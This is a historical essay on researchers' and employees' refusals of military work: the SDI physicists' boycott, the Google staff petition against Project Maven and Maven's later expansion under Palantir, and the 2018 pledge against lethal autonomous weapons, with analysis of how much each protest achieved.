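SDI's opponents in Congress talked a lot about money. In April 1985 Norman Dicks, a Democratic representative from Washington state, said they would call SDI a prime target for savings because of the federal deficit and because the program had spent so little of the money it already had. The Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation* reported that SDIO had spent 2.5% of its $1.4 billion in the first five months of the fiscal year. The second argument soon weakened, because by December 1985 the Pentagon had committed 96% of that year's SDI money to contracts and other work, according to GAO. That figure also suggests that there was no shortage of willing researchers.

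Forty-nine senators, nine of them Republicans, signed a letter criticising SDI in May 1986, the same month the organisers announced their 6,500 signatures. Physics Today's *SDI* quotes passages in which the senators objected that the Pentagon was rushing towards "a premature development decision" and that "budget growth in SDI has outpaced the progress in technology". Many physicists would have agreed with both points, but the quoted passages do not mention the pledge.

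The closest vote came a month later, on 20 June, when the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee voted ten to nine to cut more than $1.3 billion from the fiscal 1987 request. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that William Cohen of Maine was the only Republican to join the Democrats, so his vote decided it. If Cohen had said that the physicists' refusal changed his mind, that would be excellent evidence that the boycott influenced the vote. GAO's files do show that in January he and Carl Levin, a Democrat, had asked the auditors to examine whether SDIO awarded its contracts competitively. That request suggests he had doubts about how the Pentagon was running the programme, but it doesn't explain his vote.

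Reagan himself blamed the budget, asking listeners in a July radio address not to let "the budget pressures of today" destroy the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). By September, support for cuts was fairly broad. The Senate Appropriations Committee, also under Republican control, voted 26 to 1 to approve $3.4 billion of the $4.8 billion requested, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Committee Cuts 'Star Wars' Funding*.

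SDI's planned growth would have worried legislators who cared about other weapons, whatever they thought of missile defence, because every other military research programme would have had to compete with it for money. SDI received less than 4% of the Pentagon's research and development money in 1984 and almost 9% in 1987. Under the administration's plans, it would have received 23% by 1992, according to the Congressional Budget Office's figures.

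Congress discussed SDI and universities in 1986, but in quite different terms from the pledge's. A Department of Defense report on how it judged research proposals quotes the legislators who negotiated the fiscal 1987 appropriations. They observed that Pentagon investment in university research was increasing, partly because of "rising funds for the Strategic Defense Initiative". They asked the Pentagon to make sure its peer review worked and to look at ways of spreading the money more widely.

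The pledge may still have influenced legislators who never mentioned it. A senator who thought SDI's budget had outrun its technology may have got that opinion from the pledge, or felt safer holding it because most of the country's leading physicists had refused the work. But he could equally have got it from the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, Parnas's papers on software, the industrial and government scientists' open letter, or an adviser who had read none of these.

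### Why SDI moved away from lasers

SDI grew more slowly and also changed direction. By the end of 1986 the programme had shelved its space-based lasers, cut back its work on electromagnetic guns, and turned towards interceptor missiles that destroy a warhead by hitting it. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* describes the same shift and adds that the X-ray laser and other beam weapons had moved further from an actual design.

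Physics Today attributed the narrowing of SDI to money. Budget cuts in 1986 left managers unable to pursue several approaches at once. SDI's director, General James Abrahamson, warned that losing another $1 billion in 1987 would have "a major, major impact", and Congress cut $1.6 billion. The boycott seems a weaker explanation, although physicists were refusing the money and the projects that suffered were the ones with the most unsolved physics. The beam programmes relied heavily on national laboratories and contractors, which the pledge didn't cover.

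The technical problems were also severe. SDI officials told senators that launching the system might take as many as 2,000 space shuttle flights. That would have taken 125 years at the 16 flights a year NASA hoped to reach once the grounded shuttle was flying again. Officials had also come to believe that telling warheads from decoys would require hitting each object with a beam and watching how it reacted. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, later wrote in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that by 1986 the programme had "few if any technical accomplishments".

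Arms control also put pressure on SDI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nearly all missile defences but allowed research, and at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would keep SDI in the laboratory. Reagan refused. Legislators who wanted a deal, or wanted to keep the treaty, now had a reason to limit SDI to research even if they thought it might work. Conservatives, however, were impatient for deployment. A group including Senator Dan Quayle and Representative Jack Kemp wrote to Reagan that another decade of studying a far-off system was "not politically sustainable", and urged him to deploy simpler ground-based defences soon. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought SDI was losing momentum for technological, strategic and fiscal reasons, but above all for political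 ones.

### The American Physical Society's verdict on beam weapons

In April 1987 the American Physical Society released a study of directed-energy weapons, the lasers and particle beams on which Reagan's original vision largely depended. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs led the panel that wrote it. Its members came from universities, industry and government laboratories, including weapons laboratories, and had access to classified research. They concluded that even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such weapons would work and survive an attack.

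Gronlund summarises the study as "concluding that SDI was unworkable", which goes too far. The panel assessed beam weapons rather than the whole programme, and it concluded that nobody could yet know whether they would work. This was still very awkward for an administration that wanted a decision on development in the early 1990s. Gwynne writes in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the panel's findings cast doubt on several of the programme's basic assumptions, and that people inevitably read political motives into every step of the report's release.

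A footnote in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) shows that the society's archive on the study begins in 1983, two years before the pledge, so the boycott did not lead to it.

An expert panel has several advantages over a boycott for persuading a legislature. SDIO could say that the boycott's signatories worked in irrelevant fields and had never seen the classified results, but it could not say either about Bloembergen's panel. The panel also answered the question legislators most needed to settle, whether the money could buy a working weapon by the promised date. A physicist's refusal to take the money shows legislators how strongly she feels, but not whether she objects to the physics, the strategy or the president.

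Scientists had influenced missile defence policy through technical argument before. In 1970, all four former presidential science advisers testified against President Nixon's Safeguard missile defence system. Bridger credits the scientists' unity and their "largely technical arguments" with turning Congress against Safeguard and preparing the way for the ABM Treaty.

In SDI's case, it is hard to show that the panel had more effect than the pledge. Congress granted 69% of the request in the first budget after the panel's study, slightly more than the year before. In a 1987 opinion piece, *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, Richard Scribner wrote that many members of Congress were aware of SDI's "declining technical credibility" and increasingly reluctant to support it. He credited "fair-minded studies by respected scientific experts". In June 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)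 reported that House and Senate negotiators had held SDI's growth to 3% and demanded that much of the money go to long-term research instead of early weapons. This fits the panel's advice well, but it would also have suited anyone who wanted to save money or protect the treaty.

A boycott has some advantages over a panel. The pledge was ready within weeks, while the panel took years, and several thousand people who would never sit on a panel could take part in the pledge. The pledge may also have made legislators and reporters more willing to listen when the panel's report came out, though it's hard to see how anyone could measure that.

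### How SDI ended

By the end of 1989 communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe and Congress was looking for savings in the defence budget. As the Soviet threat receded, a shield against thousands of Soviet missiles became much harder to justify. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, was still unwilling to cut SDI, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) expected his position to draw criticism. Congress then granted only 64% of his request, the lowest share in the programme's history.

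Congress soon changed its mind. In 1991 it raised SDI's budget by about 40% and agreed with the Bush administration on a goal of deploying missile defences by 1996, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Confronting Byrd's Attacks on SDI*. If the physicists had persuaded legislators in 1986 that missile defence was "deeply misguided and dangerous", as the pledge put it, many legislators evidently no longer believed it. The budget fights of 1992 were partly over other uses for the money. Senator Robert Byrd wanted to take $1.3 billion from SDI so that the Navy could keep its Seawolf submarines. Another proposal would have cut the fiscal 1993 request by $2.1 billion, to $3.3 billion. An SDI supporter called that cut "potentially lethal" in the Heritage Foundation's *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget*. Congress settled on $3.8 billion.

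President Clinton ended SDI in 1993 and replaced SDIO with the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. This became the Missile Defense Agency in 2002, according to the think tank CSIS. Clinton's Pentagon gave up on space-based weapons and pursued ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles. The new organization's first budget was $2.8 billion, a quarter less than SDI's the year before but the same as SDI's in 1986. By 2024 Congress had authorised more than $415 billion for missile defence since Reagan's speech, according to Cirincione's *The Long, Sad History of Weapons in Space* (2024).

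Gronlund writes that Clinton cancelled a programme "politically wounded by this surge of expert opposition". She is describing the whole campaign, including the Office of Technology Assessment's reports, articles by senior physicists and the American Physical Society's study. Her description is reasonable for the late 1980s, but it is harder to accept as an explanation of the 1993 cancellation, which came seven years after the pledge and after both the collapse of the Soviet Union and Congress's return to missile defence in 1991. She has a stronger case when she says that SDI never got beyond research and development, which left the ABM Treaty intact until President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

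### Universities and the organisers

The pledge didn't keep military money out of universities. Shealy and others continued SDI research at Cornell, and the Pentagon's overall spending on universities was rising. Government laboratories with little history of weapons work were also taking SDI projects. At a physicists' meeting in 1986, Peter Gollon described two new SDI facilities at Brookhaven National Laboratory, with a combined cost of $15.5 million. According to Physics Today, the Energy Department had told its big research centres in January of that year to make room for classified work if there were compelling reasons.

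Refusal at famous universities can also move work elsewhere. Bridger argues that campus protest during the Vietnam War helped to change where defence research was done, because sponsors thought it risky to put laboratories near student unrest. She traces the work's move from the area around MIT to suburban companies and less radical campuses such as Northeastern University. SDI's managers therefore had more places to send work, and could do without some physics departments more easily than their predecessors could have.

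The universities that resisted, such as MIT and Cornell, objected to the use of their names but left their scientists free to apply for SDI funding. MIT's president protested before the pledge had circulated widely.

The campaign's clearest personal legacy is in the careers of its founders, Gronlund and Wright, who both went on to work on arms control for many years at the Union of Concerned Scientists. In April 2000 they and others published a report there, *Countermeasures*. *Countermeasures* argued that an enemy could defeat Clinton's proposed missile defence in many ways even if the interceptors worked perfectly. Five months later Clinton announced that he would not deploy the system, and Gronlund notes that he gave its vulnerability to countermeasures as one of his reasons. This is better evidence of influence than anything from 1986, since the decision-maker named the problem that the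 scientists had raised. But other experts had raised it too, and by then Gronlund and Wright were making their case through technical analysis. They might well have ended up in arms control without the pledge, since people who start such campaigns tend to care about the subject already.

### What historians credit, and what the archives might add

Historians more readily credit the boycott with changing scientists than with changing the budget. Bridger calls SDI "another turning point in the history of scientists' activism". During the Vietnam War, scientists had quarrelled bitterly over whether universities and professional societies should take political positions. But older advisers who had built the first nuclear weapons joined younger colleagues in opposing SDI, through both personal lobbying and a boycott. Slayton's study also focuses on how the signatories challenged military research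 on campus.

Even this credit belongs partly to Reagan, whose Star Wars speech came two years before anyone wrote a pledge. James Melcher, an MIT engineering professor who described himself as conservative, told a 1989 teach-in that the antiwar protests of his youth had left him unmoved and that his own rebellion began with the speech.

Three sets of records could settle how the boycott affected SDI. IST's files might show which researchers it approached, how many refused because of the pledge, and whether it had to accept weaker proposals as a result. The papers of the House subcommittee's staff might show how the staff arrived at $2.5 billion in May 1985, before the boycott began. Cohen's correspondence from the spring of 1986 would be worth reading first, because one changed vote on his committee would have defeated that June's cut.

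## The Project Maven petition at Google, 2018

The physicists who refused SDI money could apply to other sponsors. Company engineers have less choice, because managers sign the contracts and staff may not hear of them until months later. In 2018 thousands of Google employees asked their chief executive to give up a Pentagon contract that most of them had only just learned about. Google let the contract expire but did not agree to everything the employees had asked for.

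The contract was part of Project Maven. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, started the programme in April 2017 because American drones were collecting more video than human analysts could watch. Software was meant to pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage, in up to 38 categories. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, made Google's role public and said that the military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017.

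### What Google supplied

Google described its contribution as small and technical. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing TensorFlow, machine-learning software that anyone could download, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

Internal documents suggest a closer partnership. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a project timeline from October 2017, when Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, met 50 members of Google's team. A week later a group from Google visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the software. Google's engineers kept working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface.

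The software also needed labelled images to learn from. Google sent images to CrowdFlower, a company that pays people online for very small tasks, and its workers marked the buildings, trees and other objects in them. The Intercept (2019) found that these workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, so they could not refuse on grounds of conscience.

Google's plans went well beyond labelling. Quartz, summarising emails that Gizmodo obtained, described a proposed tool similar to Google Earth. It would let an official click on a building to see everything associated with it, or monitor vehicles and crowds across a whole city.

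Google won the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, under a contract that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, wrote that month that the deal was "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, warned that Google's involvement "will eventually get out" and suggested that the company announce it on its own terms, but it never did.

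### From the first objections to 1 June

*Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reported that a few senior engineers took their concerns about Maven to managers before most of their colleagues had heard of it. Early in 2018, a group of engineers in the cloud division also refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which keeps a customer's data on physically separate machines. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. Colleagues nicknamed the engineers the Group of Nine. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the feature would be postponed. Another source said the group had reduced the feature's scope.

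The nine refused a specific piece of work, as the SDI boycotters had, but they told their managers instead of making a public pledge. Bloomberg News noted that the air gap was not very hard to build and that Google could easily find other engineers to do it. Hölzle still seems to have given way, at least for a time, perhaps because he thought overruling nine influential engineers would cause more trouble than a delay.

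Most staff outside the cloud division learned about Maven in late February, after an employee wrote an unauthorised post on Google's internal social network. Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's article on 6 March. Google confirmed its involvement to Vanian the same day (*Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, 2018).

Google had long encouraged employees to question executives at a weekly meeting. At one in March, a woman said she had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could tell management that Maven was not acceptable. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told her that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Kowitt writes that this answer did not satisfy Google's staff. Organisers made sure somebody asked about Maven every week.

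Employees also wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel Project Maven and to draft, publicise and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". They argued, in a passage quoted in the Software Ethics Casebook, that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties".

The letter was strictly a petition, since the signatories did not threaten to resign or stop work. Signing it therefore carried little risk, especially at a company that prided itself on internal debate.

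*Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that over 3,000 people had signed the letter when the New York Times published it in April. The count was close to 4,000 by mid-May and had passed 4,000 by 1 June, and Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees, so 4,000 signatures were just under 5% of them. The reports don't give the number of signatories who worked on AI or in the cloud division, where a refusal would have done the most damage.

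In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. Some thought humans, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work. Others complained that executives had become less open, or disliked Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. One had realised they could no longer in good faith recommend working at Google, and wondered why they were still there. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, also quit. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the resignations at "dozens", but the other reports agree on about a dozen.

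Like the Group of Nine, a few employees stayed but withheld work. They refused to interview job candidates, which they called an interview strike.

More than 90 academics joined the protest with an open letter in mid-May, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who helped write the letter, had testified on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and Lilly Irani, another co-writer, had worked at Google. They wanted Google to leave Maven, bar military use of the personal data it held, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. By 1 June more than 700 academics had signed. Their letter was also a petition, and most of them had no Google work to withhold. In April, the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of industry employees, had started another petition asking companies such as Amazon and IBM to refuse Pentagon work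 too.

Diane Greene, head of Google Cloud, had told staff that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million. On 31 May The Intercept published a leaked email in which Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and said that spending was budgeted to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The next morning, at a meeting of the cloud division, Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract.

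### What Google conceded

Google did not cancel Maven. It kept working on the project until the contract expired in March 2019, nine months after the announcement.

Greene also said that Google would "not pursue similar DoD contracts", according to an email from the petition's organisers quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). But nobody had defined "similar", and people who knew about the decision told The Intercept that Google had not promised to give up other military AI contracts.

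Google published the policy, a set of AI Principles, on 7 June. The company pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technology built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" and technologies whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But Google would continue to work with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

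| What the signatories asked for | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Cancel Project Maven | Completed the contract and did not renew it |
| Rule out all "warfare technology" | Ruled out AI for weapons and for directly facilitating injury |
| Bind contractors as well as Google | Made a promise about its own AI only |
| Rule it out for ever | Said it was willing to adapt its approach over time |
| Publish and enforce the policy | Published it and set up internal reviews |

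The new rule might not have excluded Maven. The principal purpose of software that labels trucks in drone footage is image recognition. Whether it directly facilitates injury depends on how officers use the labels, and Google had always insisted that Maven was for "non-offensive" uses. The petition's phrase, "warfare technology", would have covered Maven much more clearly.

Cloud computing was another unclear case. Asaro pointed out that many of Google's cloud services relied on its AI, so even a contract for storage and email could bring AI into military use. The petition's organisers evidently saw the risk of a weak policy, because their celebratory email on 1 June warned colleagues that "we must ensure that we are not cut out of the process" of examining and governing the Principles.

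### Why Google gave way

Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) cites three people at the 1 June meeting who said Greene told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company. This is much better evidence than the SDI boycott left, because an executive responsible for the contract blamed the protest on the day she gave up the contract. However, Greene had a reason to please the staff in front of her, and "backlash" could refer to the petition, the resignations or the press coverage. These are hard to separate because employees were supplying journalists with much of their material.

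In an internal email on 8 June, Greene admitted to staff that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She regretted not correcting it earlier, but explained that a correction would have leaked and started "another 'press cycle' that would not be good for any of us".

The contract must have been easier to give up because $15 million over 18 months was very little for Google. But the sales team had wanted Maven mainly for what it might lead to. Black wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" a security certification that Google needed for other government work. She also linked Maven to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, for which it was planning the JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion. If executives had believed in those prospects, abandoning Maven would have looked expensive.

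Google's prospects were poorer than the emails suggest. Bloomberg News called the company a long shot for JEDI even before the protests, because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that large agencies use. Amazon and Microsoft also held certifications for sensitive data that Google lacked. Fortune (2021) credited employees with ending Google's interest in JEDI as well, but these weaknesses may have mattered just as much. The protest made things worse. In April a senior defence official said Google's internal ambivalence was "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner.

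It is harder to tell whether executives worried about recruiting. AI specialists were scarce in 2018, and employees who refused to interview candidates or recommend the company could have made them harder to hire. The British survey that Belfield cites, on AI workers who quit over harmful products, comes from roughly the same period, but it is now dated and covered harmful products in general, not Pentagon contracts. Laura Nolan later told a Fortune reporter, who shares her surname, that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened tech workers' leverage (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

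In Google's 2018 staff survey, the share of respondents who had confidence in Pichai and his team fell by 18 percentage points, to 74%. Maven can't explain the whole drop, because that year employees also learned of a secret project to build a censored search engine for China, and 20,000 of them walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment.

Some executives also had doubts. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, supported selling services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons. Li had wanted to protect Google's "very positive images" as a provider of humanistic AI. At a conference later in 2018, Pichai played down the protest. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said, explaining that he had listened to people who worked on building AI. He had an obvious interest in discouraging further petitions. But even by his account, employees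 changed his mind, and the views of those whom Google would have found hardest to replace mattered more than the total number of signatures.

In 2021 Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said a well-organised group of protesters had caught Google's managers "flat-footed" and started to dictate an agenda that management wasn't "100% behind". He said Google's own military veterans and their families outnumbered the protesters. Brown was an outsider who wanted tech companies to work with the Pentagon, but his account fits the sequence of events.

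Google would probably have renewed the contract if nobody had protested. Its sales team expected the work to grow, Greene had defended Maven to staff, and the company had held three town-hall meetings on the ethics of AI while trying to explain why the project was worthwhile. The petition alone may not have prevented renewal. Nearly 4,000 people had signed by mid-May, when Gizmodo judged that the pressure had done little to sway the company. Over the next two and a half weeks the petition gained few signatures, while news of the resignations spread, hundreds of academics signed their letter, and leaked emails contradicted what Greene had told her staff. Executives may already have been moving towards not renewing, but the timing suggests that these later events helped.

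### Who took over Maven

Other companies were ready to do the work. Black had described the original competition as a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", and Amazon's cloud division already had some Maven workloads in 2017. More than 100 companies attended an industry event about the programme that October. About a month after Google's role became public, the Pentagon allocated another $100 million to Maven.

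Google helped with the handover. In early 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice-president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over. The Intercept (2019), which obtained his email, reported that the new contractor would run some of its Maven workloads on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, but not on its AI products. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Employees who had wanted Google out of Maven altogether could fairly object that it was still providing cloud computing to the project.

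Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government clients, became the main contractor and turned Maven from a tool for labelling drone video into a command-and-control system called the Maven Smart System. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the system combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. It marks possible targets, friendly forces and no-strike sites on a screen, and proposes which aircraft and munitions to use against each target.

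In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract for Maven worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025.

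In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, told commanders that Maven would become a program of record, with its own line in the Pentagon's long-term budget, by the end of September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, describes Maven as the primary AI operating system of the American military, which had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in three weeks. A Pentagon official said at a conference that by September more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

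Officials also make large claims about Maven's speed. The head of the agency that then oversaw it said at a Palantir event that it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One Army corps reportedly needed about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. These figures come from Maven's users and promoters, and they measure how many targets the system processes, not how accurately it identifies them.

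Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. On that description, Maven is not a lethal autonomous weapon. But it is much more directly involved in killing than the object-labelling software Google described in 2018. Laura Nolan objected at the time that Google was building "several steps toward killer drones", and she was right at least in expecting Maven to go beyond labelling.

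### Did the withdrawal only move the work?

A critic of the petition can argue that Google's withdrawal only changed the supplier. The Pentagon still got its software, and Maven is now far larger than anything Google worked on. In 2018, Gizmodo pointed out that if Google was only providing open-source tools, as it claimed, the military could keep using them without the company's help.

The withdrawal could even have done harm. Google said Maven was meant to save lives. Asked about scepticism in the tech industry, Justin Poole, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, stressed that intelligence reduces the risk to troops (C4ISRNet, 2018). If image recognition also helps analysts avoid mistakes, one would want the most capable and scrupulous engineers to build it. The people who objected to Maven might have insisted on better testing or stricter limits than their replacements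 did. This is MacAskill's point about replacements with fewer scruples, applied to a whole company.

But the people who signed the petition had asked Google to stay out of "the business of war", and had not claimed that they could stop the Pentagon from pursuing it. An employee who believes it is wrong to help choose targets for drones has a reason to refuse even if someone else will take her place, just as a doctor may refuse to assist at an execution that will go ahead without her. By this standard the petition achieved much of its aim, although Google still rented computing power to Maven's new contractor. This argument is weaker for someone whose main concern is the people under the drones, since they are no safer if a different company writes the software.

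The protest might also have slowed Maven, because Google had great expertise in image recognition and its replacement needed time to learn the project. But Google gave the Pentagon nine months' notice and, in Walker's words, worked closely with it on the transition, which must have limited any delay. The military also had money for new suppliers and several companies to choose from. Maven's planned and actual delivery dates for 2018 and 2019 would be better evidence of a delay than its size today, because a programme can lose a year early on and still become very large.

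Another argument for the petition is its effect on the contracts that might have followed Maven. Black's team had seen Maven as the way into much larger defence deals, and Nolan writes that the protest made Google wary of any project that would help the defence industry. Employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce also campaigned against government contracts in 2018, and Kowitt thought they seemed to be following the example of Google's employees. But Google's caution did not last. By late 2021 it was seeking a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud contract. In 2025 it removed the weapons exclusion from its Principles, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its AI models on classified networks, despite a new petition from its staff.

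## The 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

On 18 July 2018, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, announced a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons at a large AI conference in Stockholm. AI researchers and entrepreneurs made the pledge in their own names. Google had published its AI Principles six weeks earlier, but those were a company's rules for itself, and Google later rewrote them. The institute, which later published the 2023 pause letter, had already published two open letters on autonomous weapons. Their signatories had asked governments to act without promising anything about their own work.

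### From open letters to a promise

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had the idea for the first letter, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales presented it in Buenos Aires in July 2015. Over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 others had signed by then, Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons*. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives a later total of 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others.

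The open letter, reprinted in EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015) after the company signed it, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". An armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a set description would count. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones would not, because humans choose all their targets. The researchers were partly protecting their own field. In a passage that Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reproduces, they worried that weapons builders would "tarnish their field" and turn the public against AI. They noted that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and they asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Signing the letter did not commit researchers to refuse work for drone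 manufacturers.

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries sent the second letter to the governments discussing these weapons at the United Nations (IEEE Spectrum, *Industry urges United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons*). In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders said they felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their technology for weapons, and they offered their engineers' technical advice. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than the accompanying press release, which called for a ban. The founders did not promise to refuse sales to weapons makers.

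*Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a press report reposted by the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes the 2018 pledge as the first in which its signatories individually promised not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The institute's announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), reports that Tegmark was excited to see AI leaders "shifting from talk to action".

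### What the signatories promised

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) states that the choice to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine". It gives a moral reason, that nobody might be to blame for the deaths, and a practical one, that such weapons would make killing easier, less risky and harder to trace. The signatories call on governments to create strong norms, regulations and laws against the weapons. Because these are currently absent, they promise to "neither participate in nor support" the weapons' development, manufacture, trade or use.

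The pledge defines these weapons almost as in 2015, as ones that select and engage targets "without human intervention". How much this covers depends on what counts as intervention. A person who approves each strike intervenes, even if she has only a few seconds to look at the screen, so a signatory could have gone to work on Project Maven and kept the promise. At the other extreme, someone might launch a drone that finds and attacks whatever matches a stored profile. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose operator can call off an attack but doesn't have to approve it falls between the two, and the signatories did not say how to treat it.

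In the announcement, Conn defined the weapons more narrowly, as systems that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. She said this excluded the drones of the time, which people controlled, and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons. These exclusions are sensible, but the text people signed does not include them.

The 2018 pledge omits the word "offensive", which the 2015 letter had used to describe the autonomous weapons it concerned. The earlier wording arguably left room for an automatic gun that guards a border and shoots anyone who crosses it. The 2018 pledge covers such a gun, even if its owner intends it only for defense, because it takes human lives without a human decision.

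"Participate in" plainly applies to an engineer who writes targeting software. "Support" could apply to an investor, a parts supplier, a professor who trains a weapons company's staff, or even a legislator. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, signed the pledge, and on a strict reading he could not vote for a defence budget that paid for these weapons. Most signatories probably meant something narrower, such as knowingly helping a particular weapons project, but each of them has to decide what counts as support.

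The signatories gave the absence of laws as their reason for acting, so new laws could raise doubts about whether the pledge still binds them. The laws of war already applied to autonomous weapons in 2018. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. But no rules existed specifically for autonomous weapons. If governments banned them all, the pledge would hardly matter, because the work would be illegal. If governments instead permitted some under restrictions, one signatory could argue that the laws are no longer absent and that she is free to build the permitted kinds. Another could reply that they had all agreed machines should "never" make the choice to kill. The second has the better argument, since the signatories gave the absence of laws as a reason and didn't make it a condition. In the terms used here, they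 made an unconditional refusal pledge, although a signatory looking for a way out could find one in the wording.

The 2018 pledge has no expiry date, no penalty and no way to check whether signatories keep it. The SDI pledge had no penalty either, but breaking it meant accepting a grant from a named office, which colleagues would probably have heard about. The 2018 pledge covers a type of weapon, whoever pays for it. Companies often develop weapons in secret and from general-purpose parts, so a signatory could break the pledge without colleagues noticing, and perhaps without being sure of it herself.

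### A researcher, a cloud company and an interceptor

The pledge also has no rule for dual-use research, meaning work with both civilian and military uses. A signatory might publish free code for recognising people in video, which a drone maker then builds into a weapon that attacks without human approval. On the more reasonable reading of "support", she breaks the promise only if she knows what she is helping with. Publishing the code would then be fine, but she would break the promise if she helped the company, at its request, to pick out soldiers in camouflage. The signatories can't have meant to include unwitting contributions, because a large share of the machine-learning researchers among them would then sooner or later break the promise just by publishing.

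It is harder to say what she should do if she keeps releasing new versions after learning that the company installs every one. She could publish under a licence that forbids use in weapons, though she never promised to. The founders who signed in 2017 had pointed out a year before the pledge that others might repurpose their technology.

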